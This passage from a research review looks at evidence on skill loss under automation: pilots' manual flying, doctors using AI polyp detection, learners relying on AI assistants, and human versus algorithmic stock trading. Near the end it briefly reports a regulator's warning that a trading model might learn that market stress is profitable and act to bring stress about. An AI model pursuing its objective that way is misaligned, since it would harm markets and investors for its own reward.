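All 16 pilots noticed the faulty altimeter, but only 69 percent cross-checked it, and 75 percent strayed from their assigned altitude. The five who did not cross-check all strayed, so seven of the 11 who did must have strayed too. Cross-checking was evidently not enough, or they did it too late. The airspeed fault was harder, because no airspeed reading in the cockpit was reliable. Air France 447 crashed in 2009 after a fault of this kind. At the first stall warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust,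 and half the pilots went on to trigger between four and 13 warnings. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest, perhaps because that training covers a few familiar faults.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds were elsewhere 20 percent of the time with full automation, 12 percent when they followed the flight director by hand and 7 percent when they flew from the basic instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (correlation 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots had stopped following the flight while the computer navigated, and so lost the habit of doing it themselves.

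With 16 pilots, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation also doesn't show that automation weakened anyone's skill. A pilot who finds it hard to concentrate would daydream and make mistakes whatever aircraft he had flown before. The pilots could also have made errors because they put in little effort in a simulator, where nobody could get hurt.

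The study also had no earlier tests of these pilots on the same tasks, so the errors may not represent a decline, and it had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. The 16 volunteers were probably better than average, since pilots who doubt their flying have little reason to volunteer for a test. Other pilots might therefore have worse hand control and make more navigation errors. But the copilot stayed silent and the warnings were disabled, which removed two protections that a real crew would have, so the results overstate how often such mistakes would go uncorrected on a real flight.

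### Hand control and mental work

Casner and colleagues were following up a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained two groups to fly by instruments in a simulator, giving one group twice as much training as the other, and tested both again after four months without practice. Participants forgot enough of the step-by-step procedures to matter in practice. Their control of the aircraft got measurably worse in some respects, but never by enough to matter in practice. US rules now reflect the same distinction. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot without passengers can still fly in clear weather after almost two years without flying, but has to stop instrument flying after six months of inactivity.

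One likely reason for the difference is that steering gives continuous feedback, so a pilot who has become a little clumsy sees the error and corrects it. A forgotten step in a procedure gives no signal until its consequences appear.

A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), did find that hand control suffers. In it, 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline flew an approach by hand, without autopilot or flight director, and the researchers measured how far they strayed from the radio beams that mark the ideal path. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision much better than total flying hours or years since flight school. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a second analysis of the same flights, describes the four groups of pilots.

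| Group | Pilots | Average age | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 16.1 | 6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 16.6 | 18 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 3.5 | 24 |

Age does not seem to explain the gap between the fleets, because the long-haul first officers were seven years younger than the short-haul captains. The type of aircraft might explain it, because every short-haul pilot flew an Airbus A320 and every long-haul pilot an A340, which is about four times as heavy. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the extra weight may even help in gusty wind, but the study cannot separate the effect of the aircraft from that of practice.

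The study also shows less about automation than its subtitle, *Flight Deck Automation Erodes Fine-Motor Flying Skills Among Airline Pilots*, implies. Both fleets were highly automated, and long-haul pilots land less often mainly because their flights are long, which would be true even if they flew entirely by hand. The study is good evidence that pilots need recent practice, and automation matters to the extent that it reduces that practice. Veillette made a more direct comparison in 1995, testing pilots used to different degrees of automation, and found that those used to more of it strayed further from the ideal path.

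Haslbeck and Hoermann's result is easier to reconcile with that of Casner and colleagues than it looks. An earlier report on the same project, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers exceeded the limits pilots must stay within to keep their licence. So about three quarters of the captains still flew acceptably, though less precisely than the first officers. Casner's pilots also flew a long-haul aircraft, but the researchers checked only for large errors, so they would not have noticed a modest loss of precision. They also had no well-practised group for comparison.

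How pilots were recruited probably matters as well. The European airline assigned its pilots to the test as part of their working schedule, to avoid attracting only the confident ones, though two captains volunteered to replace sick colleagues. The weather in the later European tests was also demanding, with gusty wind, light rain and cloud down to 270 feet.

If the loss of precision is real, most of the harm from a bad landing would fall on passengers. The airline could easily have missed the loss. Its pilots attended four simulator sessions a year, but the captains' last two sessions had concentrated on command decisions, while the first officers had practised hand flying. This difference in training probably widened the gap between the two groups in the 2014 report. It also means the airline could correct the problem cheaply by changing what captains do in sessions it already pays for.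 Haslbeck and Hoermann also suggest that pilots move between long-haul and short-haul flying more often.

Hand control may also come back quickly. In *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, Wijlens (2019) taught 38 beginners to hold a simulated aircraft steady and retested them at intervals of up to six months. Their skill faded fastest at first, and they regained it faster than they had learned it. If that holds for professionals, hand control is unlikely to show the lock-in that Lambiotte models, which depends on slow relearning. But these beginners had only just learned the task, and they may forget and relearn differently from someone with 20 years' experience.

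### Flight planning with and without a calculator

Mental skills seem more vulnerable but are hard to test properly. For *Cognitive skill degradation* (2018), Volz interviewed six pilots, who thought that calculation and estimation were among the flight-planning skills most likely to fade. She then trained students with no aviation experience to work out headings, distances and fuel on a circular slide rule. Each student had to get every answer right in a practice test before starting the five sessions, which were two weeks apart. One group always used the slide rule. Another alternated between the slide rule and a tablet version that did the calculation. A third used the slide rule in the first and last sessions and the tablet in the three between. The 2020 journal version reports the scores of the 46 students who finished.

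| Group | Students | First session | Last session | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule throughout | 18 | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Alternating | 12 | 83% | 47% | 36 points |
| Tablet between first and last | 16 | 77% | 37% | 40 points |

The tablet group's scores fell twice as far as the slide-rule group's, and the tablet group found the last session more demanding. But the slide-rule group's scores fell by 20 points even though its students practised every two weeks, so at most half of the tablet group's decline can come from using the tablet. The three groups did not differ significantly in the last session, and with six questions a session, the gap between 50 and 37 percent is less than one question.

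The longer the gap between a group's first and second attempts by hand, the more its performance fell. The gap was two weeks for the slide-rule group, four for the alternating group and eight for the tablet group. This suggests that the students forgot because they had not practised, and that the tablet itself did little harm. Testing this would require a fourth group that did nothing between the first and last sessions. The answer matters to a firm considering mixed work, because if lack of practice is the problem, an hour of manual work each week may solve it even when people use the machine the rest of the time.

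Practice alone did not improve anyone's scores. The slide-rule group dropped to 53 percent in the second session and stayed there. Volz deliberately gave the students no feedback after the first session began, so they could repeat the same mistake for weeks. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition would lead us to expect this lack of improvement. A firm that requires its staff to do some cases by hand, but never tells them how they did, may gain little from the practice.

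These students were also beginners who had known the method for about an hour. They lost a new and fragile ability, and an experienced pilot would probably keep the skill longer.

### Learning with an AI assistant

Studies of AI assistants mostly concern people who are learning something for the first time. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers tasks that required Trio, a Python library they didn't know, which is used to run several operations at once. The programmers were mostly junior and used Python regularly. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without it.

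The programmers with the assistant scored 50 percent on average, and those without it scored 67 percent. The group with the assistant had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without the assistant made more errors during the tasks and presumably learned to find them by working out what had gone wrong. This is bad for verification, because programmers need to be able to find errors when they check an AI system's work.

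How people used the assistant made a large difference. Caosun and Aral note that the programmers who delegated the coding learned the least, while those who stayed mentally engaged did better, though still not as well as the group without AI. Because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. They also took the quiz right after the tasks, so it did not measure what either group remembered months later. Caosun and Aral cite Barcaui (2025), who found that students who had studied with ChatGPT remembered significantly less after 45 days than students who had studied without it.

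The design of the assistant matters too. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. (Hamsa Bastani also helped to formulate the contracting paradox.) In each of four sessions, pupils reviewed a topic with their teacher, practised problems, and then took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had an assistant based on GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers and had safeguards that teachers had helped to design.

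The ordinary assistant raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutor raised them by 127 percent, so a school that judged by homework would have considered either one a great success. On the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary assistant scored 17 percent lower than those who had used neither, while pupils who had used the tutor scored about the same as those who had used neither. The tutor's safeguards therefore removed the harm, but the large improvement in practice produced no detectable gain in what pupils could do alone.

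Many pupils had used the ordinary assistant to get answers, and it solved only about half of the problems correctly. Current models would do much better, which would raise practice scores further. But it's hard to see how that would help with the exam, since copying a correct answer gives a pupil no more practice than copying a wrong one.

The pupils with the ordinary assistant did not think they had learned less, and the researchers detected the loss only because the pupils took an exam without the assistant after each practice session. Workplaces seldom run such tests. A junior analyst who uses an assistant every day may never have to work without it until something goes wrong, and by then nobody will know whether she ever had the skill. The experiment suggests that a firm can avoid this harm without withdrawing the tool by choosing a version that makes people do part of the work.

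None of these people lost an ability they had before. They are evidence for Bainbridge's fear about the successors of the first operators.

### Giving up sooner

People can also do worse without help even when their skill is intact. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, published by Rachit Dubey and colleagues in April 2026, reports a series of randomised experiments with 1,222 participants. Participants worked on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, some with an AI assistant and some without. When the researchers took the assistant away, people who had used it did worse on the remaining problems than those who had worked alone throughout, and they were more likely to give up. These effects appeared after about ten minutes with the assistant.

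People don't forget how to read or do arithmetic in ten minutes, so the fall in performance must come mostly from something more temporary, such as lower effort or less patience with hard problems. Part of it may be the shock of losing a helper, which could wear off after a few more questions. But lower persistence can affect skill in the long run, because people learn by struggling with problems they can't immediately solve. Someone who gives up sooner every day for a year will get less practice, even if each day's effect is temporary.

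Tests in which researchers suddenly remove a machine can confuse lost skill with a slow switch from supervising to doing. Either could explain the results of the worst-performing pilots in Casner's study. Researchers could check by keeping people working without the machine for a day or two to see whether they recover. If they recover without instruction, the problem was probably effort, but if they recover slowly and with practice, it was probably skill.

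The same distinction matters when a firm compares staff with a machine. If it tests people on the first morning after the machine goes down, it will underestimate them, and it may conclude that they can no longer do the work when they are only out of the habit of trying. Company records are better than laboratory experiments for studying a related question, how customer support agents cope during AI outages.

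### Doctors who find fewer polyps

The best-known evidence that experienced professionals lose an old skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Several AI systems now mark suspicious areas on the screen while the doctor works, and they generally help doctors find adenomas. In *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy*, Hassan and colleagues (2023) pooled 21 randomised trials and found that doctors detected at least one adenoma in 44 percent of patients when they used AI and 36 percent when they did not.

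In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared how often the same doctors found adenomas without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the centres had AI, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. In the three months before the change, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). In the three months after it, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4 percent). At the earlier rate they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, so they may have missed growths in about 39 patients that they would previously have found.

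If the fall were real and permanent, it could have serious consequences for patients. In *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, Corley and colleagues (2014) found that each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate went with a 3 percent lower risk that the patient later developed cancer. At that rate, a fall of six points would raise the risk by about a fifth. Most of the affected patients would not find out for years, but clinics could notice much sooner because every examination adds to their detection figures. This makes colonoscopy an unusually favourable case for spotting lost skill, yet researchers found the change only when they went back through the records.

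But there are good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. The study is observational, so patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the change. The centres also did 1,382 examinations in the later three months, up from 795 in the earlier three. Critics, including the computer scientist Venet Osmani, pointed out that tired or hurried doctors would find fewer growths regardless of AI.

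The results with AI support this criticism. In the later period, doctors with the system found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent without it a few months earlier. If AI helps as much as the randomised trials indicate, they should have done better than before, unless their own contribution had fallen a long way or something else had changed. A different mix of patients or a heavier workload would lower the later detection rates both with and without AI. Deskilling could do the same, but it would have to be rapid and severe.

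Even a genuine fall would not show which of the three explanations is right. Within three months, doctors may have got into the habit of waiting for the system to mark something instead of looking carefully at the whole screen, and they might recover within a week if the system were permanently removed. Or they may have become worse at recognising growths. A clinic could distinguish these by asking doctors, before and after it introduced AI, to mark what they saw in recorded examinations with known adenomas. If they still recognised the growths when they knew they were being tested, the problem would lie in attention.

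How much this matters also depends on how often the AI is off. A clinic that uses it for every patient gets its benefit and never sees how the doctors perform without it. The clinic would be worse off only where doctors now miss growths that they used to catch and the system doesn't mark, and overall detection rates would not show this unless such growths were common.

Evidence over longer periods is weaker. Ehsan and colleagues (2026) followed cancer specialists for a year after they began to use AI decision support. Caosun and Aral cite the study as finding that early productivity gains came with a gradual dulling of expert judgment, which Ehsan and colleagues call "intuition rust". "Intuition" here means an expert's sense that something is wrong before she can say why, which is close to what this report calls anticipatory skill. But the study covered one workplace and had no comparable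 group working without AI. Specialists who notice that they now think less hard about a case may have lost skill, be making less effort, or have sensibly left the routine part to the machine. Without scores from cases where the right answer later became known, we can't tell how often their judgment got worse.

### How few tests measure anticipation

Most of these tests measure whether people can do a task without help, but few measure whether they anticipate problems. Volz's pilots listed anticipating and predicting among the skills that flight planning requires, but her experiment tested only calculation. Shen and Tamkin tested how well programmers understood code that was already in front of them. The Polish study measured detection of adenomas that were already present, which is a matter of perception, although removing them prevents later cancer. Haslbeck and Hoermann studied approaches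 in which pilots tried to stay on a path that the instruments showed them continuously.

Casner's navigation task came closer to testing anticipation, because a pilot had to know what the aircraft should do next before it reached each point. But the researchers scored the resulting errors and did not record whether a pilot had foreseen a problem and dealt with it early.

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study by the aerospace company Honeywell for the Federal Aviation Administration, is the closest thing to a direct test. It compared eight airline pilots who were still flying with eight who had stopped 6 to 12 months earlier and eight who had stopped 12 to 24 months earlier. All 24 flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles while the researchers recorded what they did and said. The researchers then assessed several mental skills separately, including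 collecting information, combining it, estimating, predicting and planning.

Collecting, combining and estimating seemed to fade more than predicting and planning. An aircraft that is too high on the descent into Los Angeles has to use its speed brakes, panels on the wings that help it descend, and the automation eventually displays a message about this. Pilots could show foresight by acting before the message appeared. Lubold and colleagues found no obvious difference in how well the groups did this, and every pilot met the altitude and speed limits on the route.

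This is mildly reassuring, but pilots who had been away did worse in other parts of the trip. Before take-off, they said less about terrain, weather and what they would do if they had to abort the take-off, a decline in planning. During the climb, they took five to eight seconds longer to respond to a request from air traffic control. On the approach, several prepared the aircraft for landing unusually early or late, and two forgot to call for the landing checklist. When 11 of the pilots came back five months later, five agreed to a request to climb faster, and three of those five miscalculated the required rate.

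Prediction will also probably get worse before long as the skills beneath it in Endsley's scheme fade. A pilot who takes longer to find the aircraft's distance from the airport in the computer has less time to foresee that the aircraft will arrive too high. On an easy flight, the delay does no harm because there is time to spare. It would probably matter most when several things go wrong at once, which the simulated trip did not really test.

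Lubold and colleagues had four pilots of each group in each type of aircraft, so they could have detected only a large difference. They relied partly on what pilots said aloud, and a pilot may foresee a problem without mentioning it. They also tested the effect of time away from flying. A pilot who flies every week with the automation on still watches flights unfold, and she may learn from them or let her thoughts wander, as some of Casner's pilots did. Half of the 24 pilots entered a holding pattern incorrectly, and this was unrelated to how long they had been away. Lubold and colleagues mention that some knowledge may fade when a task becomes automatic, even among people who still do it regularly.

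A better test would measure how long before the machine's alarm each person acts on a problem that develops gradually, such as a fuel shortage or a patient's decline. Researchers would need to include cases where nothing goes wrong, to avoid the forecaster's dilemma that arises with weather records. Airlines already bring pilots into simulators several times a year and have the recordings to do this. They could score the same pilots before and after a change in automation, and compare them with pilots on a fleet that had not yet changed.

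## Trading data: what changed when algorithms replaced human traders

Stock exchanges have moved most of their trading from people to software since the 1990s, and they keep a time-stamped record of every trade. Researchers can therefore measure the effects of automation much more precisely than they can in cockpits or clinics. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) is especially useful to study because it automated in steps, kept some of its people, and closed its trading floor for nine weeks in 2020.

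### What people on the trading floor did

At any moment, a stock has a bid, the most anyone is offering to pay for a share, and an ask, the least anyone will accept. If the bid is $20.00 and the ask is $20.02, the bid-ask spread is two cents, or 10 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the price. An investor who buys a share and immediately sells it loses the spread, so the spread is a standard measure of the cost of trading. Traders who stand ready to buy and sell earn the spread as compensation for the risk that the other side knows something they don't, such as bad news about the company. Economists call this risk adverse selection.

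At the NYSE, each stock had a specialist, who matched buyers with sellers at a fixed post on the floor and traded with his own money when one side was missing. Specialists, now called designated market makers, must keep trading in their stocks fair and orderly (Congressional Research Service, *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor*, 2020). Floor brokers act for outside clients. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) gives the example of a pension fund that wanted 30,000 IBM shares. The fund could hire a broker to stand at the IBM post and buy a few at a time, judging when more buying would drive up the price.

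Much of what floor traders knew was soft information. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015) draws on the work of researchers who spent time on trading floors. An order called out in a fearful voice got a different response from one called out confidently. A broker could hint at who was selling to reassure buyers that the seller had no secret bad news. Traders also refused to deal with colleagues who broke the floor's norms, for instance by selling while prices were falling. But specialists could abuse their position, and in the 1920s some helped speculators force prices down.

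### Why algorithms took over

A computer program can split a large order into small pieces and time each one, which copies much of what the broker at the IBM post did. It costs less than a broker and can watch many stocks at once. Programs also replaced most of the dealers who made their living from the spread because, according to *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, they lowered the cost of trading for investors. The floor handled more than half of the NYSE's volume at the beginning of 1999 and less than a tenth by the middle of 2007.

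Trading became cheaper over the same years, but this doesn't prove that algorithms were the reason, because exchanges had also begun to quote prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld used a change the NYSE made in early 2003 as a cleaner test. Until then, specialists published the best bid and ask by hand. The exchange replaced this with "autoquote", software that updated the prices whenever an order changed them. It introduced autoquote for different stocks at different times, so the researchers could compare stocks that had switched with stocks that hadn't yet. Fresh prices are more useful to a program than to a person, so algorithmic trading increased first in the stocks that switched first. The researchers could not see which orders came from computers, so they used the number of electronic messages per dollar traded as a proxy.

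Spreads on the shares of large companies narrowed, mainly because adverse selection fell sharply. It probably fell because dealers could update their prices before better-informed traders took advantage of old ones. Hendershott and colleagues found no significant effect for smaller companies, but autoquote had less influence on algorithmic trading there, so the test was weaker. They were surprised that the firms quoting prices earned more on each trade. They explain that few firms had good algorithms at first, so competition did not force them to pass on the whole gain.

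This is good evidence that algorithms provide a better service on ordinary days. The spread is also about the easiest aspect of quality to measure, because every trade adds an observation. But data from a few months in 2003 could not show what the same programs would do in a crash.

### The Hybrid market

The NYSE automated further partly because of a new rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Under the rule, other exchanges could ignore the NYSE's better prices unless the NYSE filled orders automatically. Between October 2006 and January 2007, the exchange switched its stocks to a "Hybrid" system, which raised the limit on automatic orders from 1,099 shares to one million. If a stock's price moved too far too fast, the system's price bands stopped automatic trading in it and people on the floor took over.

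Hendershott and Moulton (2007), in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, compared 500 NYSE stocks with 500 similar ones on Nasdaq, which has no trading floor. The floor's share of NYSE volume fell from 15 percent in the month before a stock switched to the Hybrid Market to 11 percent in the month after. For all but the smallest fifth of companies, spreads rose by about half a basis point, or nearly 10 percent, which added about 53 cents to the cost of buying and then selling $10,000 of shares. Prices also moved over a wider range within five-minute periods.

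The NYSE's internal records identify who took part in each trade. Before the switch, trades between people on the floor moved the price less than trades between computers, which suggests that floor traders seldom took advantage of each other. Afterward, floor trades moved the price more. Hendershott and Moulton interpret this as a breakdown in cooperation. These trades made up less than 2 percent of volume, so the finding is better evidence of how the floor worked than of the total cost. It does point to a loss that tests of individual skill would miss, since it could happen without anyone forgetting how to trade. Floor traders had learned from dealing with the same people every day, and they had fewer chances to do so as more trades bypassed them.

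The published version of the study, *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (2011), is more favourable to automation. The switch cut the time needed to fill a typical order from ten seconds to less than one. Spreads still widened, but prices contained less noise, so they reflected what a share was worth more accurately.

In the 2007 draft, Hendershott and Moulton also estimated that spreads on the largest stocks would fall by more than two thirds if the floor regained half of all volume. That is hard to believe, because the floor had half of the volume in 1999, when trading cost more than in 2007, and because the estimate uses a drop of four percentage points in the floor's share to predict the effect of a rise of almost forty.

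The exchange's early attempt to combine people and machines did not satisfy its customers. Beunza and Millo report that the exchange's market share dropped sharply until a redesign in 2008 stabilised it. The new design kept the floor running alongside the data centre and used manual trading mainly for the opening, the close and crises. This resembles the worked example, where people handle a selected minority of cases. It also comes close to Bainbridge's remedy for fading skill, because floor staff practise manual trading at the opening and the close every day.

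### Nine weeks without a floor

On 23 March 2020, after people at the exchange had tested positive for COVID-19, the NYSE closed its floor and continued trading electronically. About 80 percent of its volume was already electronic. Floor brokers could no longer trade, but the designated market makers kept working remotely, so the closure ended face-to-face contact while leaving some human judgment in place.

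Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, measured the effect of the NYSE floor closure with a method called difference-in-differences. The stock market had just fallen at record speed, so comparing NYSE spreads before and after the closure would have mixed its effect with the pandemic's. The researchers used comparable Nasdaq stocks to separate the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average spread rose from 10 to 13 basis points on the NYSE and from 10 to 12 on Nasdaq. The pandemic would account for the two-point increase both exchanges shared, and the closure for the remaining point.

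The researchers found that when the floor closed, spreads widened and so did pricing errors, the temporary departures of a stock's price from its underlying value. According to the University at Buffalo School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* (2023), a summary from Roesch's university, these errors rose by 2 to 6 percent.

The NYSE reopened its floor in stages, which helped the researchers work out why the floor mattered. On 26 May a reduced number of floor brokers returned, separated by plexiglass, while market makers kept working remotely. On 17 June some market makers returned too, but they could not accept spoken bids and offers (Markets Media, *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17*, 2020). If the floor were useful only because brokers could enter orders that other people could not, the brokers' return should have restored most of the lost market quality. If it were useful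 because brokers and market makers learned from each other in person, quality should have depended on having both there. The ban on spoken bids also let the researchers separate the effect of formal bidding from that of other contact. Brogaard and colleagues concluded that meeting in person passes on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch gives another reason, that clients can leave some decisions to a broker's discretion.

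The method assumes that NYSE and Nasdaq stocks would have moved in parallel if the floor had stayed open. This is questionable for March 2020, because the NYSE lists more banks, oil companies and manufacturers, Nasdaq lists more technology firms, and the pandemic affected them differently. The Federal Reserve also announced a very large programme of market support on the day the floor closed. The staged reopenings make these explanations less likely, since neither the pandemic nor the Federal Reserve followed the NYSE's timetable. Still, the estimates are modest and describe a sudden closure that lasted a few weeks. In a longer closure, firms might have found other ways to share the same information, or they might have lost even more of it as former floor traders left the industry.

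Electronic trading otherwise worked well. In May 2020, Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* reported that no US exchange operator had suffered a major technical failure, despite record volumes. But Cboe, which runs an options exchange in Chicago, planned to reopen its trading floor because some customers had struggled to place their riskiest and most complex orders electronically. One would expect people to have an advantage with such orders, although customer complaints are weaker evidence than trading data.

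### The closing auction

The trading floor has its greatest influence at the end of the day. In a closing auction, an exchange collects buy and sell orders for a stock and matches them at a single price at 4 pm. Funds use this price to value their holdings. In *Vestigial Tails?*, Hu and Murphy (2020) estimate that closing auctions account for over 10 percent of all trading.

In the years studied, most investors had to submit their orders for the NYSE's closing auction by 3:50 pm, but floor brokers could enter or change orders until ten seconds before the close. The exchange published a running estimate of the closing price that left out the brokers' orders until 3:55. Between 2011 and 2018, the estimate just before 3:55 differed from the final price by more than 105 basis points on average, compared with about 10 on Nasdaq. About two thirds of the price movement in the NYSE auction had reversed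 by the next morning, compared with one third on Nasdaq, which suggests that the late orders pushed prices away from what the shares were worth.

Closing the floor stopped the late orders. The share of final volume matched by 3:55 rose from 56 to 84 percent, and the error in the estimated price at that time fell by 31 percent. Both changes are relative to Nasdaq, and both disappeared when the brokers returned on 26 May.

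The Buffalo summary lists auction quality among the things that got worse during the closure, which conflicts with Hu and Murphy's finding. The choice of measures may explain some of the conflict. An early estimate of the final price becomes more accurate if nobody can change an order late, but that doesn't make the final price right. Reversals are a better test of the final price, and in a later version of the paper Hu and Murphy say the closure supports their explanation of reversals too, so the disagreement remains.

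The Congressional Research Service described the early research as mixed. It set Hu and Murphy against the NYSE's own researchers, who had found wider spreads while the floor was closed and fewer orders available to trade against in the last half hour. The exchange has an obvious interest in its floor, but Brogaard and colleagues later found wider spreads too. The findings are consistent if the floor has two separate effects. During the day, people who meet in person seem to make prices slightly better for everyone. At the close, brokers have a privilege that helps their clients at the expense of other investors, whether or not the brokers have any special skill.

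### The Flash Crash

Liquidity is the ease with which investors can trade without moving the price. In rare and costly cases, nearly everyone willing to buy disappears. This happened on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, published a joint report on it that autumn. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length and adds an analysis of individual trading accounts. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades only electronically.

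| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts. High-frequency traders and others buy them at first, and some sell shares at the same time, which spreads the pressure to the stock market |
| Shortly before 2:45:28 | High-frequency traders quickly sell about 2,000 contracts they had bought. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 percent of the level that morning |
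| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's software halts trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini price steadies and starts to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In the stock market, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities take place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | Most prices are back to normal |

Kirilenko and colleagues studied the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions, which they call high-frequency traders. These traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower traders of the same type never held more than 1,500, while the fund group was trying to sell 75,000. The programs had not malfunctioned. Keeping positions small and selling quickly is sensible on a normal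 day, but it meant the programs could not absorb an order of that size.

People also contributed to the crash, starting with whoever set up the selling program. It aimed for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. As frightened traders sold contracts back and forth, volume rose, and the program sold faster. The joint report found that the same fund group had made a sale at least as large within the previous 12 months, using manual trading along with several algorithms that took account of price and time. That sale took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. It is hard to imagine a floor broker selling faster as the price collapsed, but the market was already nervous on 6 May, so the difference in method may not explain the whole difference in outcome.

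In the stock market, many trading firms' systems shut down automatically when prices moved too fast, and staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. According to the joint report, many withdrew. Some traded by hand but could follow only a few stocks, because volume was roughly ten times normal. Like Bainbridge's operator, they had to take over at the worst moment. In CNNMoney's *What hit the market?* (2010), traders said that once the serious bids had gone, programs designed to offer a penny more than the best bid were working from a best bid of zero. Some shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent.

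The NYSE stopped filling orders automatically, and people stepped in. One trader told the Los Angeles Times that traders were running around as in the old days (*NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges*, 2010). The exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most absurd prices. Beunza and Millo found that exchanges without floors had to cancel more than 15,000 trades, while the NYSE floor didn't have to cancel any. They attribute the difference to people's ability to recognise that the prices made no sense and to hold each other to the floor's norms.

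This is the best evidence in the trading data that human judgment helps in a rare, costly case, but software also helped. The NYSE's price bands stopped automatic trading before anyone on the floor had to make a judgment. The price of the E-mini, which has no floor or designated market makers, began to recover after an automatic five-second pause. The NYSE may also have moved some of the harm elsewhere, since investors could send their orders to other exchanges while it slowed down. And people on the floor have not always steadied prices. The commission that investigated the October 1987 crash found that some specialists bought shares as prices fell, while others sold.

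Regulators concentrated on trading pauses. Within weeks, the SEC had worked with the exchanges on rules to stop trading in a stock if its price moved past a set limit. The new rules were not enough on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, diverged from the value of those shares.

A month earlier, technical failures had halted trading on two US exchanges in the same week. *Designated market makers still matter* (Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi, 2017) compares the two halts. Liquidity did not change when one halt removed traders who quoted prices voluntarily, but it fell across the whole market when the other removed designated market makers. These market makers trade by computer as well as by hand, so the result may be due more to their duty to trade than to their being human, and an exchange could impose that duty on an algorithm.

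### Funds run by models

Quantitative funds also use algorithms to choose which shares to hold, while discretionary funds leave the choice to a manager. If people respond better than algorithms to unfamiliar conditions, discretionary funds should do relatively well in recessions.

According to an account of Simona Abis's research by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, quantitative US share funds beat discretionary ones outside recessions and did worse during them between 2000 and 2017. A plausible reason is that a model fitted to normal years keeps applying relationships that no longer hold, much as loan-default models did once lenders stopped screening borrowers. But the period included only two recessions, which together lasted 26 of the 216 months, so managers who did well in both may have been good at those two in particular.

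With those proportions, a quantitative fund that beat its rivals by one percentage point a year outside recessions could trail them by about seven points a year during recessions and still come out ahead. Even so, many investors might prefer the discretionary fund, because a loss hurts more when their jobs are also at risk.

Hedge funds showed no such trade-off on average. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared systematic and discretionary funds from 1996 to 2014 and found very little difference in performance, especially among funds that invest in shares. Three of the four researchers worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds, but the result doesn't favour its products much. An average over 19 years could hide the kind of difference that Abis found.

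Regulators worry more about many funds making the same mistake than about any one fund's returns. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and then all sell at once in a crisis. It added that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make stress more likely. The committee had not observed either behavior, but the high-frequency traders of 2010 showed how programs can sell together without coordination, much as the AI weather models made the same errors.

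### Who pays when liquidity vanishes

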